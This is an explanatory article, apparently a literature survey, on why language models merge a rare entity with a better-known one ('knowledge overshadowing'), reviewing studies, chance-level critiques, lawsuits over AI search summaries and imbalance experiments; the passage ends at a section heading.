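# Knowledge overshadowing: why language models give rare entities the attributes of better-known ones

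## What is an amalgamated answer about a rare entity?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use these models to look up facts, but the models sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. An amalgamated answer is a hallucination whose parts are each true of something but do not belong together. Typically, it joins the name of a rare entity, such as an obscure person, paper or place, to an attribute of a better-known one.

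In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model answered "Kaplan, Yi Tay". Yi Tay is the paper's first author, but Jared Kaplan had no part in it. He is the first author of "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a much more famous paper with a similar title and a related subject. The example comes from a case study of four prompts put to three models, which shows that the error happens but doesn't measure how often.

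### Facts, weights and probabilities

Researchers commonly write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is the paper, the relation is "has the author" and the object is Yi Tay. A second fact, about the famous paper, has the same relation but a different object, Kaplan. An amalgamated answer combines the subject of one fact with the object of the other. Because both facts have the same relation, the answer is always of the right type (a person's name when the question is about a person), and a reader has no reason to doubt it.

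A model can draw an answer from its weights or from text in the prompt, such as a pasted document or web search results. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model has retained of its training text. "Closed-book" tests leave out the supplied text, so knowledge in the weights is the only source of the answer (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*). A claim about how models recall facts therefore needs evidence from closed-book tests.

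The cases that have reached the courts mostly don't meet that requirement. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), Google's AI-generated search summary blended the biography of MacIsaac, a Cape Breton musician, with that of another man with the same last name. A First Nation near Halifax cancelled MacIsaac's concert after its leaders read that he had convictions for internet luring and sexual assault. The Canadian radio station 105.9 The Region (2026) reported that he sued Google for $1.5 million and ended the suit in July 2026. Microsoft's Bing produced a similar blend in 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* describes output that merged Jeffery Battle, a veteran and adjunct professor, with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted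 of trying to join the Taliban.

Both are amalgamated answers, but neither is good evidence about recall. A search system can give the model pages about both men, so the model may confuse them while reading rather than while remembering. MacIsaac's case is also the opposite of what any theory based on fame would predict, because he is an award-winning musician and the model gave him the obscure man's record.

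A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software running the model either picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Once the model has written "Kaplan", that name becomes part of the text that shapes the next step, and "Yi Tay" can still follow. The printed answer doesn't show the probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely token, a model that gives Kaplan 51 percent and Tay 49 percent prints "Kaplan" first, just as a model that gives Kaplan 99 percent does, although a small change in the first model's probabilities would make it print the correct name.

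"Rare" and "better-known" need a measure too. The relevant measure is popularity in the training data, meaning how often an entity or a fact occurs there, but outsiders can count that only for models whose developers publish the data. For most models, researchers use page views, citation counts for papers, or the number of links to an entity's Wikipedia page as proxies. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A proxy may be badly wrong in individual cases. If the fact in question is who wrote a paper, for example, its citation count can mislead, because thousands of citations may discuss the paper's results but seldom name every author.

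Rarity alone does not produce amalgamated answers. *Beyond Questions* compared three groups of 200 entities, from least to most popular, by measuring recall (how much of the reference knowledge about an entity a model produced) and precision (how much of what it produced was right). From the least to the most popular group, the recall of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 0.24 to 0.39, while its precision hardly changed, from 0.76 to 0.79. On obscure entities, that model mostly left things out. DeepSeek V3.2 was less precise on the obscure group (0.51) than on the popular one (0.63), but that difference does not show where the false statements came from.

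### Three errors that share a name

The literature on these failures runs together three errors that call for different evidence.

A borrowed attribute is a wrong answer that comes from a particular entity resembling the one in the question. In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) studied programs that match a name in a text to the right entry in a catalogue of entities. They said that one entity overshadows another if the two share a name and the first is more common. For example, Michael Jordan the basketball player overshadows Michael Jordan the machine-learning scientist. They tried three programs on a sentence about machine learning that mentioned Michael Jordan, and none picked the scientist.

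They then tested eight programs on 904 overshadowed entities, the 904 namesakes that overshadowed them, and 904 obscure entities that mostly had no namesake. The best program scored 0.35 out of 1 on the overshadowed group. Two human annotators averaged 0.96 on a small sample of snippets that both considered clear enough to decide. Every program was most precise on the obscure entities without namesakes, so rarity did little harm unless the entity also shared a name with a better-known one. These programs were given the relevant sentence and only had to choose a catalogue entry, so the result does not carry over directly to a language model that recalls an attribute from its weights. It does suggest looking for a difference between rare entities that have a well-known neighbour and equally rare ones that have none.

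An ignored condition is a different failure, in which the answer meets only some of the question's requirements. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen, an Alibaba model, for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. The model answered as if the question did not include "African". No rare entity appears in the question, and no attribute moved from one named subject to another. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When told that a dead cat goes into Schrödinger's box, it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0 percent. When a longer prompt listed the dead cat among the other contents of the box, it answered 50 percent, the answer to the well-known puzzle about a live cat. The error did not come from missing knowledge, since the longer prompt also contained the word "dead".

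People make this mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues use the term for errors that a model makes on one wording of a question but not on another with the same meaning.

The remaining error is a common answer, meaning a popular item of the right type with no special tie to the entity in the question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that in multiple-choice questions where "none of the above" was correct, models chose it 11 percent of the time and chose the most popular named entity 34 percent of the time. Their confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 whether they picked an obscure or a famous option, even though accuracy fell from 0.45 for obscure picks to 0.03 for famous ones. The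 size of that fall must depend partly on how often the test made a famous option the right one. A model that favors popular answers when it is unsure will often give a rare entity the attribute of a popular one.

The Kaplan answer fits all three descriptions. Kaplan wrote a paper with a similar title, so his name may be a borrowed attribute. Zhang and colleagues treat the answer as an ignored condition, in which the phrase "scaling law" led the model to overlook the rest of the title. Kaplan is also a sensible guess for anyone who has to name the author of some scaling-law paper. One answer cannot show which description is correct, but a set of matched questions could. The questions would vary the famous neighbour while keeping the field and the type of answer the same. If the wrong name changes with the neighbour, the attribute is borrowed, but if the same few famous names appear whatever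 the neighbour is, the model is giving common answers.

Some tests are designed so that a wrong answer both ignores a condition and confuses two named people. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists equally well, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose, with web search off. In one example, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description states that the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, so a model that answers "Einstein" makes both errors. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent across eight model configurations.

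Most overshadowing experiments test whether models ignore a condition, such as a gender, a negation, or an unusual ending to a proverb. The claim that rare entities receive the attributes of famous ones is instead about borrowed attributes. The formal definition allows the rare name to be treated as the ignored condition, but the two cases differ in an important way. "Female" and "dead" occur millions of times in every model's training data, so a model that disregards them has failed to use something it learned. The title of an obscure paper may have occurred only a handful of times, so if it has no effect on the answer, the model may never have learned anything from it.

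### What "knowledge overshadowing" means

The term dates from July 2024, when Zhang, Li and colleagues studied the model OLMo in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Because OLMo's developers publish its training text, the researchers could compare the model's answers with counts from that text. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model listed Fei-Fei Li, the journalist Emine Saner, and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The frequent pairing appeared 431 times in the training text, and the rare one never appeared. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Einstein.

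Their definition concerns a prompt with two conditions, A and B. Write p(y | AB) for the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers y when the prompt contains both, and p(y | A) for the probabilities when it contains A alone. Condition A overshadows B when

p(y | AB) ≃ p(y | A).

The model's answers with the detail are nearly the same as its answers without it. Suppose two questions ask about a paper on scaling laws. One includes a detail that picks out the famous paper, for which the correct answer is Kaplan, and the other includes a detail that picks out the obscure paper, for which the correct answer is Tay. If neither detail has any effect, the model treats both questions as if they asked only about "a paper on scaling laws". The training text links that description to Kaplan far more often than to Tay, so the model answers Kaplan both times. This is correct for the famous paper,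 but for the obscure one it is a false, amalgamated answer.

Suppose the imbalance ratio is P, meaning that the training data contain P examples of the frequent fact for every example of the rare one. A model that made no use of the detail distinguishing the two questions, and otherwise reproduced the frequencies in its data, would give the frequent answer with probability P/(P + 1), or 91 percent at ten to one and 99 percent at a hundred to one. Imbalance therefore determines which answer the model favors when it does not use the detail. It does not by itself explain why the model fails to use the detail, since a model that used it properly would answer both questions correctly at any ratio.

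Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with the relative hallucination rate, R, which is how often the model gives the frequent answer to the rare question divided by how often it gives that answer to the frequent question. If a model outputs "Kaplan" for the famous paper 90 percent of the time and for the obscure paper 45 percent of the time, R is 0.5. R ranges from 0, when the model never mixes the two facts, to 1, when the detail has no effect on the answer, and real cases lie in between. The OLMo list began with Li, who does meet the condition, so the word "female" may have had some influence on it.

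The 2025 paper restates the definition in terms of shared and distinctive words, and adds that a fact need not be rare to be overshadowed, only less prominent than a competing one. Provatorova and colleagues had already observed this about names, noting that an overshadowed entity can be too popular to count as obscure. "Rare" in this subject therefore nearly always means rarer than something similar. The opening example fits this usage, since many machine-learning researchers would recognise Yi Tay's paper.

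All of this describes the model's behaviour. The condition p(y | AB) ≃ p(y | A) holds whether the model never stored the rare fact, stored it but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved both facts and output the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues describe knowledge representations as competing with and suppressing one another, which sounds like an explanation of the mechanism, but their evidence consists of training frequencies and outputs. They leave the study of the model's internal representations to future work.

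There are three competing explanations. The first is crosstalk, in which one stored fact interferes with the recall of another because the internal representations used to look them up overlap. The second is a popularity prior, in which the model favours common answers before it takes the details of the question into account, and gives one when those details carry too little weight. The third is over-generalisation, in which the model applies a learned pattern that holds in most cases, such as "scaling-law papers are by Kaplan", to an exception. Zhang and colleagues favoured over-generalisation when they introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing", while Hu and colleagues based their theory on a prior that comes from frequencies in the training text.

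## How often do wrong answers come from a better-known entity?

To count amalgamated answers fully, researchers would have to trace each wrong answer to the entity it is true of, check that this entity resembles the one in the question and is better known, and compare the total with what chance would produce. Published studies do parts of this. Most test only whether the wrong answer is a more popular name than the right one, which is much easier but doesn't show where the name came from.

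### Popularity and accuracy

Researchers have known since 2023 that popularity predicts accuracy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models answer a question correctly more often when there are more relevant documents in the training text. Mallen, Asai and colleagues found a similar pattern in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the link holds in models with public training text, such as Pythia-12B. In their survey of this work, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a strong inverse correlation between how often a fact occurs in training text and how often models hallucinate about it.

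These results cover when a model fails, but not what it answers instead. A model that never learned who directed an obscure film could name a famous director, an equally obscure one or a person who doesn't exist, and its accuracy would be the same in each case.

### Are the wrong answers more popular than the right ones?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, examined the wrong answers themselves. They asked six models three kinds of closed-book question: who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages, across languages, linked to its Wikidata entry. They also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the answer and the entity in the question.

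About 40 to 70 percent of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) were more popular than the right answer, depending on the kind of question. About 20 to 40 percent appeared with the question's entity in more documents than the right answer did. Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to give familiar names when they can't recall the answer.

They give no chance level for either figure, and the first means little without one. If someone draws two names at random from the same list, the first is more popular than the second 50 percent of the time, which falls within the reported range of 40 to 70 percent.

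Half is only the starting point, because models tend to miss the questions whose right answers are obscure, and almost any name beats an obscure one. The size of this effect has a limit. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and picks each wrong answer at random from the list of all right answers in the dataset. With probability 1 − *a* it picks the right answer to another question that it missed, which is more popular than the answer it should have given half the time. With probability *a* it picks the right answer to a question it got right, which is more popular with some probability *w*. Ignoring ties, the chance level is

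(1 − *a*)/2 + *a·w*.

If popularity doesn't affect which questions the model misses, *w* and the chance level are both one half. If every answer the model gets right is more popular than every answer it misses, *w* is 1 and the chance level reaches its ceiling of (1 + *a*)/2. Any share above that ceiling needs another explanation. The table applies the ceiling to the figures Ni and colleagues report for five open models, Llama-3-8B and four Qwen models.

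| Question | Accuracy | Wrong answer more popular than right one | Ceiling for chance | Wrong answer in more shared documents than right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21–72% | 48–64% | 61–86% | 5–10% |
| Performer of a song | 12–36% | 44–60% | 56–68% | 9–16% |
| Birthplace of a player | 4–13% | 69–79% | 52–57% | 33–47% |

For films and songs, the pull towards popular names is hard to tell from chance. Only one of the ten results exceeds its ceiling (Qwen2.5-7B on songs, 60 percent against 56), and three fall below half. For birthplaces, all five models exceed their ceilings by at least 12 percentage points. The list of right answers contains each city once for every player born there, so the models named large cities more often than players come from them.

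That excess looks like guessing. Ni and colleagues had the software pick the most likely token at every step, so a model with no information about a player will always name one of the few likeliest cities, whereas random sampling would sometimes produce a small town. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different answers. Accuracy also suggests guessing. With the other measures held constant, all three models tested for this were right more often when the true birthplace was a popular one, and a model that guesses large cities will be right about the players who come from them. These are common answers in the sense used earlier, and they need not have come from a better-known player.

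ChatGPT made a different kind of error on films. It missed only about 6 percent of the questions, and its wrong answers had a median popularity of 5, compared with 21 for the correct directors. The typical wrong name appeared with the film in two documents. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model may name a film's producer instead of its director. The model would then be confusing two attributes of the same film rather than taking one from a better-known entity.

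The chance level for shared documents must be far below half, since a director picked at random will seldom appear in any article about the film. Even 5 to 10 percent may be more than chance, though Ni and colleagues did not measure the chance level. The birthplace figures are harder to interpret. A player and his true birthplace typically appeared together in a single document, so a wrong city needs to share only two documents with him to exceed that, and a large city can appear in a player's article because he played there.

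The models also gave higher probabilities to wrong answers about films and songs when those answers appeared in more documents with the film or song (partial correlations of 0.14 to 0.66). This relation disappeared for birthplaces. Wrong answers that are associated with the subject are therefore harder to catch, at least for anyone who relies on the model's confidence. But neither measure tests whether a wrong director came from a second, similar film. Scientist QA, the test by Hu and colleagues, avoids this gap by naming the rival entity in the question.

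### Tests with a known chance level

The rate expected by chance is easier to work out for multiple-choice questions. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by adding noise to their weights, deleting parts of them or compressing them, and recorded which answers went wrong. In 48 to 62 percent of the errors, the model chose the wrong option that appears most often in Dolma, a public training corpus. An even spread across the wrong options would give 33 percent. Because the comparison covers only wrong options, an obscure right answer cannot inflate the result.

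When the damaged models had to write out a capital and got it wrong, the capital they gave was more frequent than the right one in 62 to 100 percent of cases. That figure has the same weakness as the one for ChatGPT, because damage removed rare capitals first. A more informative result is that a capital's own frequency predicted whether the fact survived when the country's frequency was held constant (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.70), while the country's frequency predicted almost nothing when the capital's was held constant. The models therefore tended to retain the capital of an obscure country if the capital itself was mentioned often.

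Wang and Bagci call their error analysis exploratory, and it uses Dolma as a substitute for the models' training data, which most of the developers have not disclosed. The models also knew these facts before they were damaged, so their errors show which wrong answers a model gives as it loses a fact it had learned. A model that never learned the fact may make different errors.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tested undamaged models by changing the popularity of the wrong options while keeping the question the same. When the three wrong options were picked at random, models chose from the more popular half of the list about 50 percent of the time, which is the chance rate. When all three wrong options were made more popular than the right one, accuracy rose from 44.9 to 45.5 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 29.3 to 33.6 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Famous names that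 have little to do with the question may be easier to rule out than obscure names that fit it. Commercial models lost accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1 to 58.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4 percent.

Two other figures from that work are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers report that, on questions the models could answer without options, 99.8 percent of errors went to an option more popular than the right one. But every wrong option in that version of the test was more popular, so the figure follows from the design. In the finding about "none of the above", the most popular of the three named entities drew 34 percent of the choices, but each would have drawn about 30 percent if popularity had no effect.

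### Counts from the training text

OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, is public, so researchers can count occurrences directly instead of relying on page views or Wikipedia links. Zhang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for famous examples of a category with an added condition, noted which condition it ignored, and counted how often the competing pairings appear in Dolma.

They report five prompts, two of which, on female AI scientists and on the theory of relativity, appeared earlier. When asked for outstanding male nurses, the model listed footballers and a woman. The frequent pairing occurred 112,177 times in the corpus and the rare one 5,124 times. When asked for black scientists, the model listed white and Asian scientists and an actress (120,650 against 15,204). When asked for famous homosexual marriages, it listed Barack and Michelle Obama, along with Ellen DeGeneres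 and Portia de Rossi, who do fit the request (15,446 against 4,045).

In all five cases, the ignored condition belonged to the rarer pairing. The model failed at ratios ranging from 431 to none down to about 1.6 to 1, for the relativity question. Five failures cannot show whether failure becomes more likely as the ratio grows. Testing that would take many prompts, including some the model answered correctly and some where the two pairings were equally common. None of the five prompts is about a rare named entity, so the probe covers only ignored conditions.

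Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, did a much larger count. They searched the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two newer OLMo models for every mention of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. These were the 200 least-mentioned and 200 most-mentioned entities of each type in a random sample. Across all 2,000, the average rank correlation between Wikipedia page views and number of mentions was 0.76, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the least-mentioned entities, the correlation was 0.10.

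Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones but can barely rank the obscure ones. The overall figure also makes page views look more reliable than they are, because the sample leaves out entities of middling popularity. It is hard to tell from Wikipedia measures which of two rare entities appears more often in a model's training data, and claims about amalgamated answers often depend on that comparison.

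Mozafari and colleagues also asked the models which of two entities was more popular. The larger model's judgments followed the number of mentions slightly better than page views did (0.80 overall and 0.31 among the least-mentioned entities). So the models have learned roughly how common entities are in their training text, which a popularity prior would require. The experiment didn't test factual questions, and it doesn't show that this knowledge leads models to answer with a more familiar name instead of the right one.

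### Blends of well-known papers

Scholarly references are useful here because a reader can check each part separately. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. For the references to real papers, the similarity between the model's reference and the true one rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75).

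One of the faulty references was to a paper with 19,612 citations. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in conference proceedings in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in the journal *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced a single reference that listed Goodfellow's group as the authors, with the exact title of the earlier paper and the journal of the later one. It also gave the year as 2023 and added a subtitle typical of survey articles, "A Review and New Perspectives". Both originals are among the most cited papers in the field, so a model can evidently mix up two items without a large difference in popularity if they are similar enough.

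Niimi calls this memory interference and compares it to what happens in a Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into one that matches none of them. He offers this as an analogy, without measurements from inside the language model, and doesn't count how many of the 68 faulty references were blends.

Other faulty references have more than one possible cause. "Switch Transformers" is by William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer, but GPT-4.1 listed Shazeer first, dropped the other two and added four people who didn't work on it. Niimi attributes this to incomplete memory of the record. Publication years were unrelated to citation counts (correlation 0.04), and he suggests that the model estimates a year from when research on the topic was most active. The model would then be giving a common year in a reference whose title and first author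 it recalls correctly.

Citation counts also have gaps. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses them to compare the references that models of different sizes recall. About 10 percent of its candidate references had no confident match in the catalogue that supplied the counts, and the unmatched papers were disproportionately obscure.

### Evidence against a link with rarity

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between a concept's rarity and hallucination. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge notes with certain phrases marked, and asked for each phrase's code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of hallucinated codes was −0.04, meaning that rarer concepts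 produced only slightly more hallucinations.

They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED. A SNOMED code is a long number whose last digit is a checksum, calculated from the other digits to catch errors. A model writes the number piece by piece and can easily produce one that matches no concept. In most settings, a wrong checksum accounted for more than 99 percent of the codes that broke SNOMED's formatting rules. Inventing a code is a different error from giving one concept the code of another, and it is unclear what a theory about competition between stored facts would predict about it.

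The models did substitute real but wrong codes. By the study's reference labels, only 35 to 52 percent of the codes that existed were right for the marked phrase. Some of the rest will be near misses, such as a code for a slightly broader concept, but any popular codes that displaced rare ones would also be among them. Born and colleagues did not relate these errors to frequency. Their frequencies also came from 100,000 hospital notes and may be a poor guide to frequencies in the models' training text. They work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system and whose software supplied many of the reference labels.

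*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) presents a more direct challenge. It divides Llama-3-8B's false answers into those that draw on something the model has learned to associate with the subject of the question and those that do not. Errors based on a learned association occurred mainly with popular subjects, as measured by monthly page views. For rare subjects, errors without one were more common.

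This fits the film questions, where the typical wrong answer from most of the open models never appeared in the same document as the film. If the pattern holds in other models, wrong answers about a rare entity will mostly have no particular tie to it, and models will confuse related facts mainly when the subject is common in their training data, as with Goodfellow's two papers.

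## Does imbalance in the training data make the frequent fact replace the rare one?

Famous entities appear more often in training data than obscure ones, but people also write about them at greater length and in more varied contexts. Counting a finished model's wrong answers therefore can't show whether imbalance causes them. A researcher who writes the training data can change how often a fact occurs and keep everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 by fine-tuning (further training) existing models on invented facts, and in 2025 they also trained models from scratch.

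### How the experiments work

Each training set has two groups of statements that share some text. Call the shared text X. In the frequent group, X comes with one of m different details, a₁ to aₘ, and the answer is always the same, Y_a. In the rare group, X comes with a different detail, b, and the answer is Y_b:

X + a₁ → Y_a, X + a₂ → Y_a, …, X + aₘ → Y_a

X + b → Y_b

The imbalance ratio P is m/n, where m is the number of frequent statements and n is the number of rare ones. The 2024 experiments used ratios of 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1, and the 2025 experiments added 2:1 and 5:1.

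Zhang and colleagues print one complete set from their location task, with P at 5:1. The shared text is a question about where an event took place. Five event descriptions have the answer "Dubai", including one about Sylvano Bussotti learning jazz and one about a survey of Pidgeon Island. A sixth, about the company Majorette moving its headquarters from Paris to London, has the answer "Istanbul". The answers are unrelated to the events. The researchers took the descriptions from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, so that the facts were unlikely to be in the models' earlier training data.

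The other tasks have the same structure. In the date task, the answer is a year in the future. In the gender task, the prompt describes what a person does and the answer is the person's gender, which is sometimes assigned as "non-binary". The negation task pairs a frequent question about who *is* a renowned physicist with a rare one about who is *not*. Another dataset replaces all the words with random tokens, so a model's earlier knowledge of the world can't affect the results.

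In the fine-tuning experiments, the models went through the training statements 40 times and then answered the same questions. The test required no inference about new cases, so a model that had memorised its training data would get every answer right, including the rare one.

Suppose a trained model gives "Dubai" an average probability of 0.90 on the five Dubai questions and 0.54 on the Majorette question. The relative hallucination rate R is then 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. The division corrects for how well the model learned the frequent answer. If the model had given "Dubai" a probability of 0.54 on all six questions, R would be 1. R does not depend on how the model distributes the remaining 0.46 on the Majorette question, which could go to "Istanbul" or to a city that appears in neither group.

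### What happened as the imbalance grew

The 2024 results for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, are as follows.

| Task | R at 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Location of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender of a person | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Negation | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
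| Random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

Zhang and colleagues found the same upward trend in every task and with every model they tried, though the levels differed widely. On event dates at 100:1, for example, R was 26.3 percent for Pythia-410M and 59.4 percent for Mistral-7B. (Larger models tended to have higher rates, which a later section takes up.)

The random-token results are the clearest evidence that imbalance causes the frequent statement to replace the rare one. Because the sequences have no meaning, neither the content of the rare statement nor the model's earlier training can explain the replacement. With 100 frequent statements for each rare one, Llama-2-7B gave the frequent answer to the rare prompt as readily as to the prompts where that answer was correct.

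In the 2025 dataset, each set for the natural-language tasks contains exactly one rare statement, whether it has two competitors or a hundred. A model that goes through the data 40 times therefore sees that statement 40 times at every ratio. R still rose with P as the researchers added statements with the other answer, so the rare statement's low count can't be the whole problem. Within these training sets, imbalance causes the frequent answer to replace the rare one.

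The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. The 2025 dataset has ten sets per ratio for each natural-language task, so each rate at a given ratio is based on ten rare statements. If each statement came out either right or wrong, a true rate of 50 percent would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The 2024 paper reports variations of less than one point, but these are between repeated training runs and may not show how much the results would change with different events. There is also no 1:1 condition, so we can't tell how often these models mix up two equally common facts, and therefore how much of R is due to imbalance.

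### The logarithmic law

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues summarised the effect of imbalance in a formula:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Multiplying P by a given factor always adds the same amount to R, so going from 10:1 to 20:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. α sets the size of that increase, and P_c is the ratio at which R would be zero.

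The location results in the table follow this pattern closely. They rise by 23.2 percentage points between 10:1 and 100:1. A logarithmic curve through the results at those two ratios predicts 60.4 percent at 25:1 and 67.4 percent at 50:1, and the experiment gave 59.4 and 67.8. The date results fit less well, because R rose slowly at first and then faster. The same method predicts 55.6 and 63.0 percent for them, about five and four points too high. For Pythia-1B on random tokens, by contrast, R rose quickly at first, from 38.9 to 80.3 percent between 10:1 and 25:1, and then flattened out at 99.5 percent.

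That flattening is unavoidable, because a logarithm grows without limit and R can't exceed 1. The formula reaches 1 when P equals P_c·e^(1/α) (with natural logarithms). For the location task, that is a ratio of about 1,270:1, which isn't extreme for real text. A paper with 20,000 citations and one with ten differ by more. The formula also fails at low ratios, since R can't be negative. Extended downwards, the location curve gives an R of 28 percent at 1:1 and reaches zero only when the supposedly rare fact is about sixteen times as common as the frequent one. The true curve must therefore bend, probably into an S shape, and a logarithm can describe only its middle.

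The length of the shared text has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues define the relative length L as the number of tokens in the shared text and the rare detail together, divided by the number in the rare detail. In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count "singer" as a one-token detail and the other six words as shared, so L is 7. When L is 1, the statements share nothing. The researchers tried values up to 100 and fitted the formula

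R(L) = β log(L/L_c),

where β and L_c are again constants. A short detail in a long prompt is thus easier to override than the same detail in a short one. They suggest that a short detail carries too little information to stay distinct from the text around it.

The length effect could also come from how the training error is averaged. The models learned to predict every token of each sentence, and the answer is only a small part of a long sentence. If the training procedure averages the error over all the tokens, the answer may account for only about one percent of it when L is 100. The frequent answer has many more repetitions than the rare one to make up for this. Training on the error from the answer token alone would show whether the length effect remains.

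Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the law could predict hallucination before training. They fitted its constants on models trained from scratch on random tokens, then used them to predict R for models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks, which by 2025 included arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs. The average relative error was 8.0 percent. For example, predicting 54 percent when the experiment gave 50 percent is an 8 percent relative error.

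Such a small error is surprising next to the 2024 results. At 10:1, Llama-2-7B had an R of 78.5 percent on random tokens and 45.7 percent on event dates, so a curve fitted to the random-token result would overestimate the event-date result by 72 percent. Among other differences, the 2025 models for random tokens started untrained, and the researchers kept L at 5 while varying P. The good match probably depends on settings like these, so a developer would have to know how to choose them before using the law to forecast errors about real facts.

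### Many cases with one answer

A larger problem is that the frequent group, at 100:1, contains a hundred different details that all lead to the same answer. In the location set, Bussotti's jazz lessons, the survey of Pidgeon Island and Majorette's move each occur once. Only the answer "Dubai" is popular, because no event in the set occurs more often than any other.

A model trained on that set can get five questions out of six right by learning to answer "Dubai" whenever a question is about an event's location. Majorette is the exception to this rule. Zhang and colleagues observe that in this task the model ignores the whole event description and gives the dominant location. A model that had learned the rule but not the exception would do the same.

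Popularity in real text usually takes a different form. The famous scaling-law paper is popular because thousands of documents repeat its title, not because a thousand different titles have Kaplan as their author. In the experiments, raising P both makes the frequent answer more common and adds cases that support a rule, so the results can't show which change drives R. For example, a model might make many errors when a hundred people share a birthplace but none when one person's birthplace is repeated a hundred times.

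This flaw is not equally serious in all of the data. In the arithmetic task, the frequent group consists of many wordings of one fact, that 8 is less than 11, and the rare group consists of many wordings of another, that 9.8 is greater than 9.11. This is closer to one popular fact repeated in many documents. The 2024 paper also uses looser notation, with a single symbol, B, for the frequent detail in the random-token data. B could stand for one recurring sequence. If it does, those results are closer to the case of a famous name than the location results are. Even then, the rare random sequence has no more in common with the frequent one than with any other, apart from the shared text.

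An experiment to separate these factors would need at least four training sets. Suppose a rarely mentioned person, Elena Marovec, was born in Oslo, and her biography appears ten times in each set.

- In one set, a single person with a similar name, Elena Marovic, was born in Lisbon, and her biography occurs a thousand times in varied wording.
- In another, the person with a thousand biographies has an unrelated name, such as Tobias Quent.
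- A third set replaces the one popular person with a hundred people who have similar names, were all born in Lisbon, and have ten biographies each.
- The last set also has a hundred people born in Lisbon, but none of their names resembles hers.

"Lisbon" then occurs equally often in all four. Including many people born elsewhere would keep Lisbon from being the only sensible guess. A control with equal numbers of biographies for the two Elenas would provide the missing 1:1 baseline.

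The explanations introduced earlier predict different error patterns. If the model is biased towards common answers, it should output "Lisbon" about equally often in every set. An over-general rule about birthplaces should cause more errors when a hundred people were born in Lisbon than when one was. Crosstalk between overlapping keys should cause the most errors when Marovec has a famous near-namesake, and few or none when the famous person is Quent.

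### Experiments that come closer

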